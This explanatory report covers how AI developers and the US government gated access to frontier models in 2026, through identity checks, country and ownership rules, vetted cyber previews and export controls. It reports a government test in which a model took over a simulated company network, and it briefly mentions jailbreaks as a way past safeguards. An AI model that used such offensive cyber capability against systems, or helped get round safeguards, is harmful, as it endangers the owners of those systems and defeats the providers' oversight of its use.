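# Government Gating of Frontier AI Access: Identity Checks, Jurisdiction Rules and Vetted Previews

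## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model?

Restricting access to an AI model, or gating it, means making its use depend on who the user is, where the user is, or when the user asks for it. Gating mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, have restricted access in some form since at least 2019. In 2026 governments began to intervene as well. The US government asked OpenAI to hold a model back and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, both for security reasons. A model that is good at finding flaws in computer networks helps both the people who fix those flaws and the people who exploit them, and gating is an attempt to help the first group without helping the second.

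### Hosted and open-weight models

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are tuned during training. A hosted model stays on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it.

After release, a developer keeps much control over access only if the model is hosted. Every request to a hosted model goes to machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can require a login, block some requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model altogether, which nobody can do once outsiders have copied the model file. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its model Claude Fable 5 for every customer in the world. *Anthropic's AI models are back online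 after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the company switched it back on about two weeks later.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes a model as both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which they can use within set limits without holding the information. He argues that a developer who can only publish or withhold information has no way to allow the harmless uses and nothing else. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive replies and so published the model without the code that produces text. This stopped users who didn't look any further, but those who found substitute code online had full use of the model. A developer also can't take information back after releasing it, or stop recipients from sharing it.

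The distinction between downloadable and hosted models is not absolute. A developer can encrypt a downloadable model so that it runs well only with a secret key, or issue licences that expire. Shevlane called such efforts an uphill struggle because the software is on somebody else's machine. Developers don't have complete control over hosted models either. A customer can collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, a practice called distillation, and the original developer cannot shut off the copy.

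### Two earlier proposals

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, smaller versions first, because it worried about automated disinformation. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, traces today's phased releases back to that decision. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 as structured access, partly because users could modify the versions they downloaded. His early example was GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers and opened to approved users.

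Those models are now outdated, but his vocabulary still applies. Use controls determine who may use a model and for what, and they can be built into the software or into the procedures around it. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients can remove medical material from the training data, or it can vet applicants and reject anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. In these terms, most of what governments and companies argued about in 2026 was procedural use control.

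Shevlane also raised the objection that restricting access concentrates power in AI companies, which have products to sell and little accountability for whom they admit. He answered that open release does not distribute that power either, because it lets each person use the model as they like but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. He added that governments or independent bodies could set standards for access. Governments have since become involved, though in the United States hardly in the way he hoped. RUSI complains that the American threshold for early government access is classified, so outsiders cannot see the criteria.

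*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government adapt a banking rule for compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips on which developers train AI models. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who a client is, who really owns the client and how risky the business looks, and to keep checking afterwards. Compute providers already count each customer's chip-hours for billing, so they could tell when a customer neared the amount of computing that a frontier model needs (Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of GPT-4). The provider would then ask for incorporation papers, a list of directors, the owners' nationalities and birth dates, and a rough account of the purpose. Egan and Heim expected evasion, since a developer could split up a training project just as bank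 customers had split up transactions to stay under a $10,000 reporting limit.

The KYC proposal covered the development of models, not the large-scale use of finished ones. AI companies that run KYC checks on their own users are therefore using the method for a different purpose. The reasoning about reversibility still applies, because a provider can cut off remote access at any stage, whereas an exported chip can't be recovered. Part of the proposal has become law for chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, remote use of more than a set amount of computing. The government expects chip suppliers to keep records of the KYC checks that foreign data centres run, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*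 (2026).

### Why April 2026

Egan and Heim wrote of frontier models that could one day carry out sophisticated automated cyberattacks. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, measured something close to that in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April and offered it only to selected defenders, through a programme named Project Glasswing. AISI tested it on a simulated company network, in a 32-step exercise that runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover and would take humans an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's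 Claude Opus 4.6.

The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending that network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The result is therefore evidence only that Mythos Preview can take over a small, weakly defended company system once somebody has let it in. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed to complete a second exercise, built around industrial control systems. About a month later, a newer version finished that exercise in 3 of 10 attempts and the original in 6 of 10, according to a follow-up quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

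Some people thought the alarm was overdone. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair argument against panic but a weaker one against gating, because the launch was not a clean test of ungated access. As RUSI notes, OpenAI had its own vetted tiers for cybersecurity work with GPT-5.5.

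Financial officials acted while the debate was still going on. Reuters' *Canada regulator cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos in warning to banks* reports that the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair held an urgent meeting with bank chiefs. It also describes an email of 29 April in which Canada's banking regulator warned that models like Mythos leave institutions much less time to deal with a risk.

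### One customer at four gates

A provider that gates a hosted model has to find out who the customer is, which jurisdiction they belong to, and whether it is their turn to get access. The provider can then grant or refuse access, or choose which safeguards to apply. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests.

A hypothetical security firm in Toronto can illustrate how these restrictions interact. Of its thirty staff, one is a US citizen, a few are French or Indian citizens, and the rest are Canadian. Banks pay the firm to break into their systems and report weaknesses before criminals find them.

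The provider first checks identity. It uses company records to confirm that the firm is registered, and it confirms that the people who log in are who they claim to be, usually by matching an identity document to a face. For an honest firm this is mostly paperwork. The provider gains somebody to hold responsible and a way to keep out people it has already expelled, but it learns much less about what the firm will do with the model. Egan and Heim identify the same limit for compute, where a provider can easily collect a customer's statement of purpose but can hardly verify it.

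Jurisdiction is more awkward, because the Toronto firm belongs to several at once. Its office and bank account are in Canada, its majority owner might be a fund in Singapore, and its staff hold four different passports. A rule about location admits the firm if Canada is on the list, a rule about ownership admits it if Singapore is, and a rule about nationality can admit some of its staff and exclude others. The US order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in June was a nationality rule, covering every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Under that wording alone, only one of the firm's thirty people, an American, could have kept using the model. In practice everybody lost access because Anthropic's controls at the time could not separate US citizens from other users, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude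 Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised that customers as well as developers should consider internal controls on the nationality of AI users, so the Toronto firm might have to check the nationality of its own staff.

Even if the firm gets through, it may still have to wait if the model is in a vetted preview, a period in which only selected organisations may use it. A preview can come before general release or replace it. The Canadian government has said that it has access through Project Glasswing, but Reuters could not establish which Canadian banks, if any, were using Mythos. The firm could therefore be testing a bank that already has a better tool, with no way of knowing. It is also hard to find out how to qualify. Since June, the US government has helped choose the "trusted partners" that get early access, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's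 AI Whitelist* describes a sought-after programme that outsiders struggle to understand.

The remaining gate controls which safeguards apply to a user. The clearest case is a pair of products that Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's launch post. Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests that concern cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or that are meant for distillation. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards.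 It also planned a version for selected biologists with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters on, which the launch post calls Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another.

Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. An accountancy practice might never notice them, but staff at the Toronto security firm spend their days turning flaws in, for example, a bank's login page into working exploits, which is what the safeguards are meant to stop. The firm has Fable 5 but cannot use it for this work. To get the safeguards lifted, it would have to return to the identity gate and prove more about itself, through the trusted access programme that Anthropic said it would open to cybersecurity organisations. The safeguards are also the only gate that a user can try to get past with a prompt. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards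 should prevent, does not help a user who has no account or the wrong passport.

### Choice, request and order

When a firm is denied access to an AI model, the developer may have made the decision itself, acted at a government's request, or followed a government order. The firm's position is quite different in each case.

Anthropic itself decided in April to keep Mythos Preview within Project Glasswing because it judged the model too dangerous for general release. It could widen access at any time. A customer it turns away can apply again or try a competitor.

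OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June followed a government request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model to customers the Trump administration had approved, while saying that such a process should not become the long-term default. A request has no legal force. The executive order of 2 June that set up the government's pre-release reviews describes participation as voluntary, and HSF Kramer notes that it expressly creates no licensing requirement. However, the firm's lawyers doubt how voluntary the arrangement is, because Anthropic became subject to export controls ten days after the order. RUSI likewise warns that governments can also compel what companies offer voluntarily.

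The June directive to Anthropic was such a command. It was a legal order based on export control law, which requires a company to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. Anthropic disagreed with the government's reasons in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) but complied. An order is the harshest of the three for customers, but it gives them something to contest. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian teams lost access, went to court over the directive, and it probably could not have sued over a mere request.

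In practice the categories overlap. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, it offered the model to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. On 26 June, with the export controls in place, the government allowed Anthropic to redeploy the model to a group that the company described in almost the same words, but this time the limit was a condition of legal permission. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration had started to decide which companies get the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since choosing a model's first customers is different from approving its release.

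## How do providers check who a user is, and what does a verified identity unlock?

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking for proof of identity from organisations that use its API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. Organisations whose representative showed a government ID got access to more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI also launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes a model's cybersecurity safeguards for users who prove their identity. Anthropic now runs its own version, the Cyber Verification Program. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI as focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

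### Checking a person

Any user may be asked to verify their identity. OpenAI occasionally asks people for a copy of their government ID to confirm they are eligible for its services, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. Anthropic asks for verification when users try to access certain capabilities, and sometimes as a routine account check, according to *Identity verification on Claude*.

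The user first photographs an identity document. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept only physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* excludes photocopies, screenshots, scans and digital licences, and Anthropic's list is nearly the same. The likely reason is that an image of a passport is much easier to steal than the passport itself. The rule also blocks people who misread the instructions. A user of OpenAI's developer forum, ryanlldridge, reported failing because the photo showed an ID on a screen, and then being unable to try again.

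The user may also have to take a live selfie, which the verification service compares with the portrait on the ID to link the document to the person holding the phone. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026), a paper on the author's own identity product, notes that services such as Persona also run liveness detection, which tests whether the camera is pointed at a real face or a picture of one. Persona handles these checks for Anthropic and for OpenAI's cybersecurity programme.

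A bank would next compare the customer's name with lists of sanctioned people. AI companies are vaguer about this step. OpenAI says that its review of a business may include "compliance or risk screening", but doesn't list what it screens for. Individuals who want trusted access go through a know-your-customer check as well as the ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Watchlists catch only people who are already on them and who apply under their own names.

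OpenAI does not explain individual verification decisions, and its staff cannot override them. Anthropic gives people several attempts, and those who use them all can contact the company through a form. Failing the check does not necessarily mean losing existing access at either company, and OpenAI lets people who are not approved keep theirs.

Anthropic leaves the ID images and selfies on Persona's systems, where its own staff can look them up, for example to review an appeal. For age checks it uses another company, Yoti, which deletes the images as soon as it has checked the user's age and sends back only a pass or a fail, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*. The images aren't needed after an age check, but a provider that may later need to establish who misused an account needs a record that somebody can consult. Keeping that record creates privacy risks.

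Banks are supposed to keep checking their customers, and OpenAI also repeats its checks in some cases, including when a user's account security changes. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, individuals in its cybersecurity programme who switch off the required login protection lose access and must verify their identity again. The guide also describes a case in which OpenAI found a technical fault in its own verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to reapply, so a "verified" label does not always mean that the process worked as intended.

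### Checking an organisation

To verify an organisation, the provider checks its paperwork and a person who acts for it. The hypothetical Toronto firm that tests banks' security would give Anthropic its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying would show an ID. OpenAI may ask for official documents and evidence that the applicant has authority to complete the check, and it may compare the answers with business or tax records.

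OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a longer procedure for the company's cybersecurity programme, now called Daybreak. A firm first fills in a form. Persona then emails the contact named on it to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate counterpart of know-your-customer. Next, OpenAI reviews whether the firm is eligible and suitable, and tells it which models, workspaces and users the approval covers. Access begins only when an administrator at the firm switches it on for particular staff or projects.

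Neither company's published list of things to prepare mentions beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a business. Persona or the providers may look them up anyway, but if they don't, the Singapore fund that owns most of the Toronto firm might go unnoticed at this stage. Egan and Heim's proposal for compute providers emphasizes ownership much more.

The companies ask far more about staff and stated use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers of access. The Toronto firm would need the middle one, Red Team Access, which covers authorised break-in tests and writing exploits. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, membership of an international incident-response forum, or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm that has none of these must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about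 its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. All testing firms must attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use, and protect logins against phishing. Each may give access to at most 75 people.

Approval at this tier still wouldn't let the firm use the model for client work. Anthropic's default approval covers a company's own systems, and a firm that tests other people's must apply again for each service it offers. In the type of service closest to the Toronto firm's, the firm's own staff operate the model and the bank receives only the finished, reviewed report. OpenAI likewise limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes OpenAI's separate partner programme for companies that want to use its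 models in services for clients.

Some applicants will fail for reasons unrelated to their paperwork. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. It also commits Anthropic to more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Both are judgements about where the capability might end up, which a registration number cannot settle.

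### What each scheme unlocks

OpenAI launched its trusted access programme on 5 February 2026 alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. In April it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less and can analyse compiled software without the source code. Willison noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that Persona processed individual applicants' ID photos. The current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

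| Scheme | Who applies | What they provide | Who processes it | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API organisation verification | Organisations that want certain models or features | Business records, one person's ID and possibly a selfie, or both | OpenAI's help page names no outside company | Those models or features, sometimes after further approval |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue for individuals | Adults on a paid plan who do defensive security work | ID, intended use, a hardware security key | Persona (as of April 2026) | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
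| OpenAI, Daybreak for organisations | Companies with authorised security work | Intake form, business check, list of users | Persona, then OpenAI | Blue: as for individuals. Red: fewer refusals on the newest models too, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic, identity verification | Users who meet a prompt | ID and possibly a selfie, plus registration details for a business | Persona | Certain capabilities, or clearance in a routine check |
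| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Identity or business check, description of the work | Persona, then Anthropic | Fewer blocks on malware analysis and on confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team and Specialized Access | Organisations only | All of that, plus proof of expertise or authority and stricter security | Persona and Anthropic, with the US government for the Specialized tier | Break-in testing and exploit writing; at the Specialized tier, tests of critical infrastructure |

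Other companies have left more of the checking to their customers. In 2025, businesses using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud could set access permissions for their own staff, and Google offered similar administrator controls for its Gemini app, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). These controls let a business manage its employees' access, but the AI company doesn't learn from them who those employees are.

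A verified identity alone unlocks fairly little. An individual with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the more advanced GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards unless the user belongs to an organisation with Red approval, which individuals cannot apply for. GPT-6 Cyber, at the top of OpenAI's range, requires another approval in addition to Red and, by default, accepts API requests only from IP addresses the customer has registered. Anthropic's scheme is similarly tiered. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, and it sets no target for Specialized Access.

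Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier. OpenAI warns that the model may still refuse a Daybreak user's requests, and that the systems around it may block them.

Customers who use a model through a cloud company also face the check. Somebody who uses Claude on Google's or Microsoft's cloud must link that account to Anthropic's verification portal and apply there. Amazon's Bedrock service is harder to include, because Anthropic's programme relies by default on human review of automated safety flags, which Bedrock did not yet support in October. OpenAI gave a similar reason in April for limiting its more permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it may see less about who is using them and why. Both companies therefore tend to pair verification with monitoring of what verified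 users do.

### What the check proves

A successful check gives the provider good evidence that a particular person or company exists and took part in the application, so the provider has someone to hold responsible for misuse. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which makes a ban harder to evade.

An identity check cannot establish intent. A criminal may have a valid passport and no record, and an honest researcher may turn to crime a year later. The check doesn't establish competence either, so Anthropic asks for certificates and past work at the higher tiers. Those documents are good evidence of skill, but a skilled attacker could hold the same certificates.

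It is also hard to know who is using an account after the check. An analyst told IT Brew in 2025 that OpenAI's method verified the organisation rather than each user. Once one representative had shown an ID, colleagues could work under the same verification, as could anyone who obtained the organisation's API key, the password that a program sends with each request. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tightened their controls. Individual Daybreak members had until 1 October 2026 to set up a physical security key, a small device whose credentials can't be copied to another machine. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting such keys from them on 15 December 2026. These measures make stolen credentials much harder to use remotely, but they don't stop an authorised employee from misusing their access or lending a colleague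 the laptop and security key.

Requests to a finished AI model often come from a program rather than a person. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, contrasts this with know-your-customer checks on companies that train models, which are large, identifiable customers with long-running jobs. A finished model instead receives a huge number of small requests. One attacker can also spread requests over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

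MacGuire proposes tying each AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, to a verified human. The human can delegate permissions to the agent, which can pass on to other agents only the permissions it already has. Revoking a delegation also revokes any that depend on it. A person would have to approve risky actions with a hardware-backed login. This would make it much clearer who is responsible for an agent, but MacGuire is describing his own product and offers no proof that it is secure, and a malicious human could approve each step.

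Providers put much of the responsibility on the customer. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* makes a customer organisation responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials. The customer must report changes to the information it gave on the form, and tell OpenAI at once if it suspects misuse. If a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms, the customer covers OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on liability. This gives an established company a strong reason to watch its staff, but it would hardly deter someone who set up a shell company for one attack.

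### The case for permissions that follow the user

The argument for identity checks is that the same request can serve legitimate or malicious ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might send before fixing the flaws and an intruder might send before exploiting them. A rule based only on the text has to treat both users alike, so a strict rule gets in the way of the developer and a lax one helps the intruder. If the provider knows something about the user, it can relax the strict rule for people it has reason to trust and keep it for everyone else.

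In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it does not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers to rely on clear, objective criteria such as identity verification, which it can automate over time. Under such criteria, a two-person security team could qualify as easily as a large bank.

The argument is right that text often doesn't reveal a user's purpose, and a better filter can't recover information that isn't in the text. But a passport supplies only the user's name, which helps indirectly. People with a career and a home address have more to lose, and the provider can look up a record of honest work. Identity checks should therefore deter curious amateurs and employees tempted to cut corners. They should matter far less to someone working for a hostile government, who has little to fear from a closed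 account and may have help with the documents. Ansari similarly rates the technical controls in his survey as ready for use only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company that runs the model cooperates.

The argument also depends on the strict rule for unverified users being effective. If an unverified user can jailbreak the ordinary model into writing the same exploit, an attacker has no reason to apply for verified access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and says they work in combination with its other safeguards.

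The fairness point has held up less well. At the lower tiers, the criteria are fairly objective, and an independent researcher can meet them. But when OpenAI decides on Daybreak applications, it also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is a matter of opinion. Anthropic considers who an applicant works for and reviews its top tier with the US government. Both companies seem to have concluded that identity alone doesn't justify giving someone access to their most dangerous tools. That is sensible for security, but it means someone must decide, case by case, who gets the best defensive tools.

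### A hypothetical million applicants

The usefulness of an identity check depends heavily on what share of the people it screens are malicious. The numbers that follow are hypothetical because the providers' verification pages give no error rates.

Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply for an account and 100 of them are malicious. An identity check stops 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the others. It therefore stops 80 attackers, lets 20 through, and refuses 19,998 honest people, or about 250 for every attacker stopped. Only about 0.4% of the people refused are malicious, so a refused applicant is still almost certainly honest.

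Suppose the provider gives everyone the ordinary model with its safeguards on, and checks only the 10,000 people who want them relaxed.

| Who faces the check | Malicious users who pass | Honest users refused | Malicious share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000, of whom 100 are malicious | 20 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| 10,000, including all 100 malicious users | 20 | 198 | 29% |
| 10,000, including all 100, with a stricter check | 5 | 990 | 9% |
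| 10,000, including only 1 malicious user | 0 or 1 | about 200 | 0.4% on average |

In the second row, the same 20 attackers get in, but the check refuses 99% fewer honest people, so a refused applicant is more likely to be malicious. The smaller tier also makes a stricter check practical. The one in the third row stops 95% of malicious applicants and refuses 10% of honest ones. Applied to the full million, it would turn away 99,990 honest people, which no company would accept, but in the small tier it turns away only 990, who can still use the ordinary model.

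The last row qualifies the second. A small tier makes refusals more informative only if attackers are concentrated in it. If they are as rare there as everywhere else, 99.6% of refusals still fall on honest people. There is some reason to expect concentration, because the tier offers what attackers want. But attackers who don't apply can still use the ordinary model, and stopping them depends on that model's safeguards.

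The example also assumes that everybody applies once. If a malicious applicant has an independent 20% chance of passing each time, three attempts raise the chance of passing at least once to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. OpenAI warns that multiple verifications may lead to blocked access, while Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cybersecurity programme try again after seven days. Retries also help honest applicants, since only about 8 of the 999,900 would fail three times in a row if their attempts were also independent. In practice attempts are not independent, because an applicant can replace a blurry photo but will fail every time without an accepted document.

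## How do location, billing and ownership decide which models a customer can use?

Many access rules depend on where customers are, where they pay from, or who owns their company, rather than on their identity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer their models only in countries on a published list, and Anthropic also refuses firms majority-owned by companies from unlisted countries. The US government has also sorted countries into tiers, mostly for AI chips rather than models. Providers can rarely observe a customer's country directly, so they rely on signals, which can point to different countries.

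### Network addresses and phone numbers

The easiest signal to collect is a device's network address, or IP address, because it comes with every request. Databases match these addresses to countries, but the match shows where a connection joins the public internet, which isn't always where the user is. Suppose the one American at the hypothetical Toronto firm, who lives in Toronto, visits a client in Shanghai. On the hotel's Wi-Fi, she has a Chinese address. If she switches to mobile data, she probably has a Canadian one, because phone companies usually carry a roaming customer's traffic back through the home network. She would also appear to be in Canada if she connected through her firm's private network. If a multinational sends all its traffic through one office, its whole staff appears to be there.

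A phone number shows where an operator issued it. Anthropic accepts only numbers from supported locations and refuses those from internet calling services, according to its *Verify your phone number*. OpenAI's *Can I use a premium number, landline, Google Voice* similarly restricts users to mobile numbers because the company associates other types with fraud. But people often keep their numbers when they move, so a location check based on phone numbers rejects an engineer who has just arrived in Toronto with a Chinese number and accepts a Canadian who has moved to Shanghai.

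In late 2025, Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* stated that users of its Claude app had to be physically in a supported location as well as have a phone number from one.

### Payment and company records

The first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued the card, and so the country. Banks mostly issue cards to local residents, but expatriates may keep using an old account for years. In 2025 Anthropic advised customers with declined cards to check that the billing address matched the card's country of origin. A French tester at the Toronto firm who pays with a French card and gives her Toronto address would have a mismatch, even though both details are true.

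Anthropic uses the billing address to calculate tax. This address is supposed to be the main place of business that receives the product, but according to Anthropic's *Understanding your billing address and tax calculation*, customers who sign up online are assigned the address on their payment method. If a head office in Toronto pays for a team in Mumbai, the bill shows Canada. Customers can ask Anthropic to change the address if they send a value-added tax (VAT) registration certificate or, in the United States, a business licence, a tax ID or proof of the state of incorporation. These documents are better evidence than a card because a public authority issued them, but they don't show where the staff are, and a company can register for VAT in a country where it only sells things.

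Prepaid usage credits are an even weaker signal of a customer's country, because a balance is linked to a country only through the card or bank account used to buy it. A firm can buy credits in one country and have staff in others spend them.

Customers who reach a model through a cloud company also choose the region where computers handle their requests. They may choose it for speed, for price or to comply with data protection law. A Canadian bank might choose Frankfurt, for example, so the region doesn't establish where a customer is based.

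Unlike location and billing, corporate ownership shows who could ultimately control the customer. The provider has to work out ownership from company registries and the customer's own answers. If a multinational's Dublin office has a Chinese parent company, having Irish managers and customers doesn't help it qualify under an ownership rule.

Errors can add up when a provider combines signals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five signals each indicate the wrong country for 2% of honest users, and that the provider refuses anyone with even one wrong signal. It would refuse 2% of honest users if the same people were wrong on all five, and 10% if the errors never overlapped. Real errors probably overlap a good deal, since an expatriate tends to have a foreign card, phone number and tax record. This overlap reduces the number of people refused, but leaves them with little proof of where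 they live. Meanwhile, someone trying to deceive the provider can rent a local number or go through a reseller.

### The companies' own rules

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require business customers and their users to follow the company's list of supported countries. Customers must cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. They may not give access to people, companies or countries that US export or sanctions law excludes. Anthropic can suspend customers who break these rules. It must normally give 30 days' notice before ending a contract, but it can end one immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service.

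Payment does not override the country list. Anthropic may require customers to prepay in credits, and its commercial terms do not tie those credits to a country, though separate credit terms also apply. The Toronto firm could therefore hold credits that its American employee has no right to spend from her hotel in Shanghai. A cloud account does not exempt a customer from the list either. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's cloud required both the customer and its users to be in supported countries. OpenAI likewise warns that it may suspend accounts used outside its listed countries.

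Until 4 September 2025, a Chinese company could use Claude through a subsidiary in a supported country. Anthropic closed this route with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It now bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from an unsupported country, wherever it operates, including any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* describes this as the first policy change of its kind by a major US AI company.

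Anthropic argues that a Chinese parent company may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its employees would prefer, and that it can pass the demand on to a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic also worries that such subsidiaries could distil its models.

This is a reasonable case for looking at ownership as well as location, because a parent company still controls a subsidiary that it moves to Dublin. But ownership is a crude measure of risk. The ownership rule excludes a Chinese-owned firm that writes accounting software for Irish restaurants, but admits an American-owned firm with a thousand engineers in China, whom the Chinese authorities can also pressure. The location rule bars those engineers from using Claude at their desks, but their colleagues elsewhere can use it and send them the results.

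Indirect ownership is also hard to measure against the 50% limit. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of the Singapore fund, and the fund owns 60% of the Toronto firm. The Chinese company's share of the Toronto firm is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, which is below the limit. Yet it controls the fund, and the fund controls the firm. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it calculates indirect ownership, but the broader wording about control would probably cover this case. To apply it, Anthropic would first have to trace the chain of owners.

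### Government tiers for chips and model weights

The US Commerce Department has tried several times to control who can use American computing power from abroad. In January 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses they connected from, and to find out who really owned each account. The companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreigner trained a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks. The identification requirement was based on an executive order from January 2021. The reporting requirement was based on an October 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had still not finalized the proposal later that year, and its status since then is uncertain.

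The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, was much more ambitious. It divided the world into three groups of countries:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Canada, Japan, Taiwan and the UK | Few limits |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland | Caps on quantity, with extra allowances for approved companies |
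| Restricted | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau | Almost none |

The rule would also have required a licence to send a model's weights abroad if training had taken more than 10^26 calculations. Models with published weights were exempt, and there was an exception for companies with headquarters in the allied group. A customer in Delhi could still have used a hosted model, because using one doesn't involve receiving its weights.

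In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Eighteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, formally repealed the rule through an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Bureau confirmed there that nobody had ever enforced the Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the country tiers and the control on model weights, National Law Review reports.

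### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

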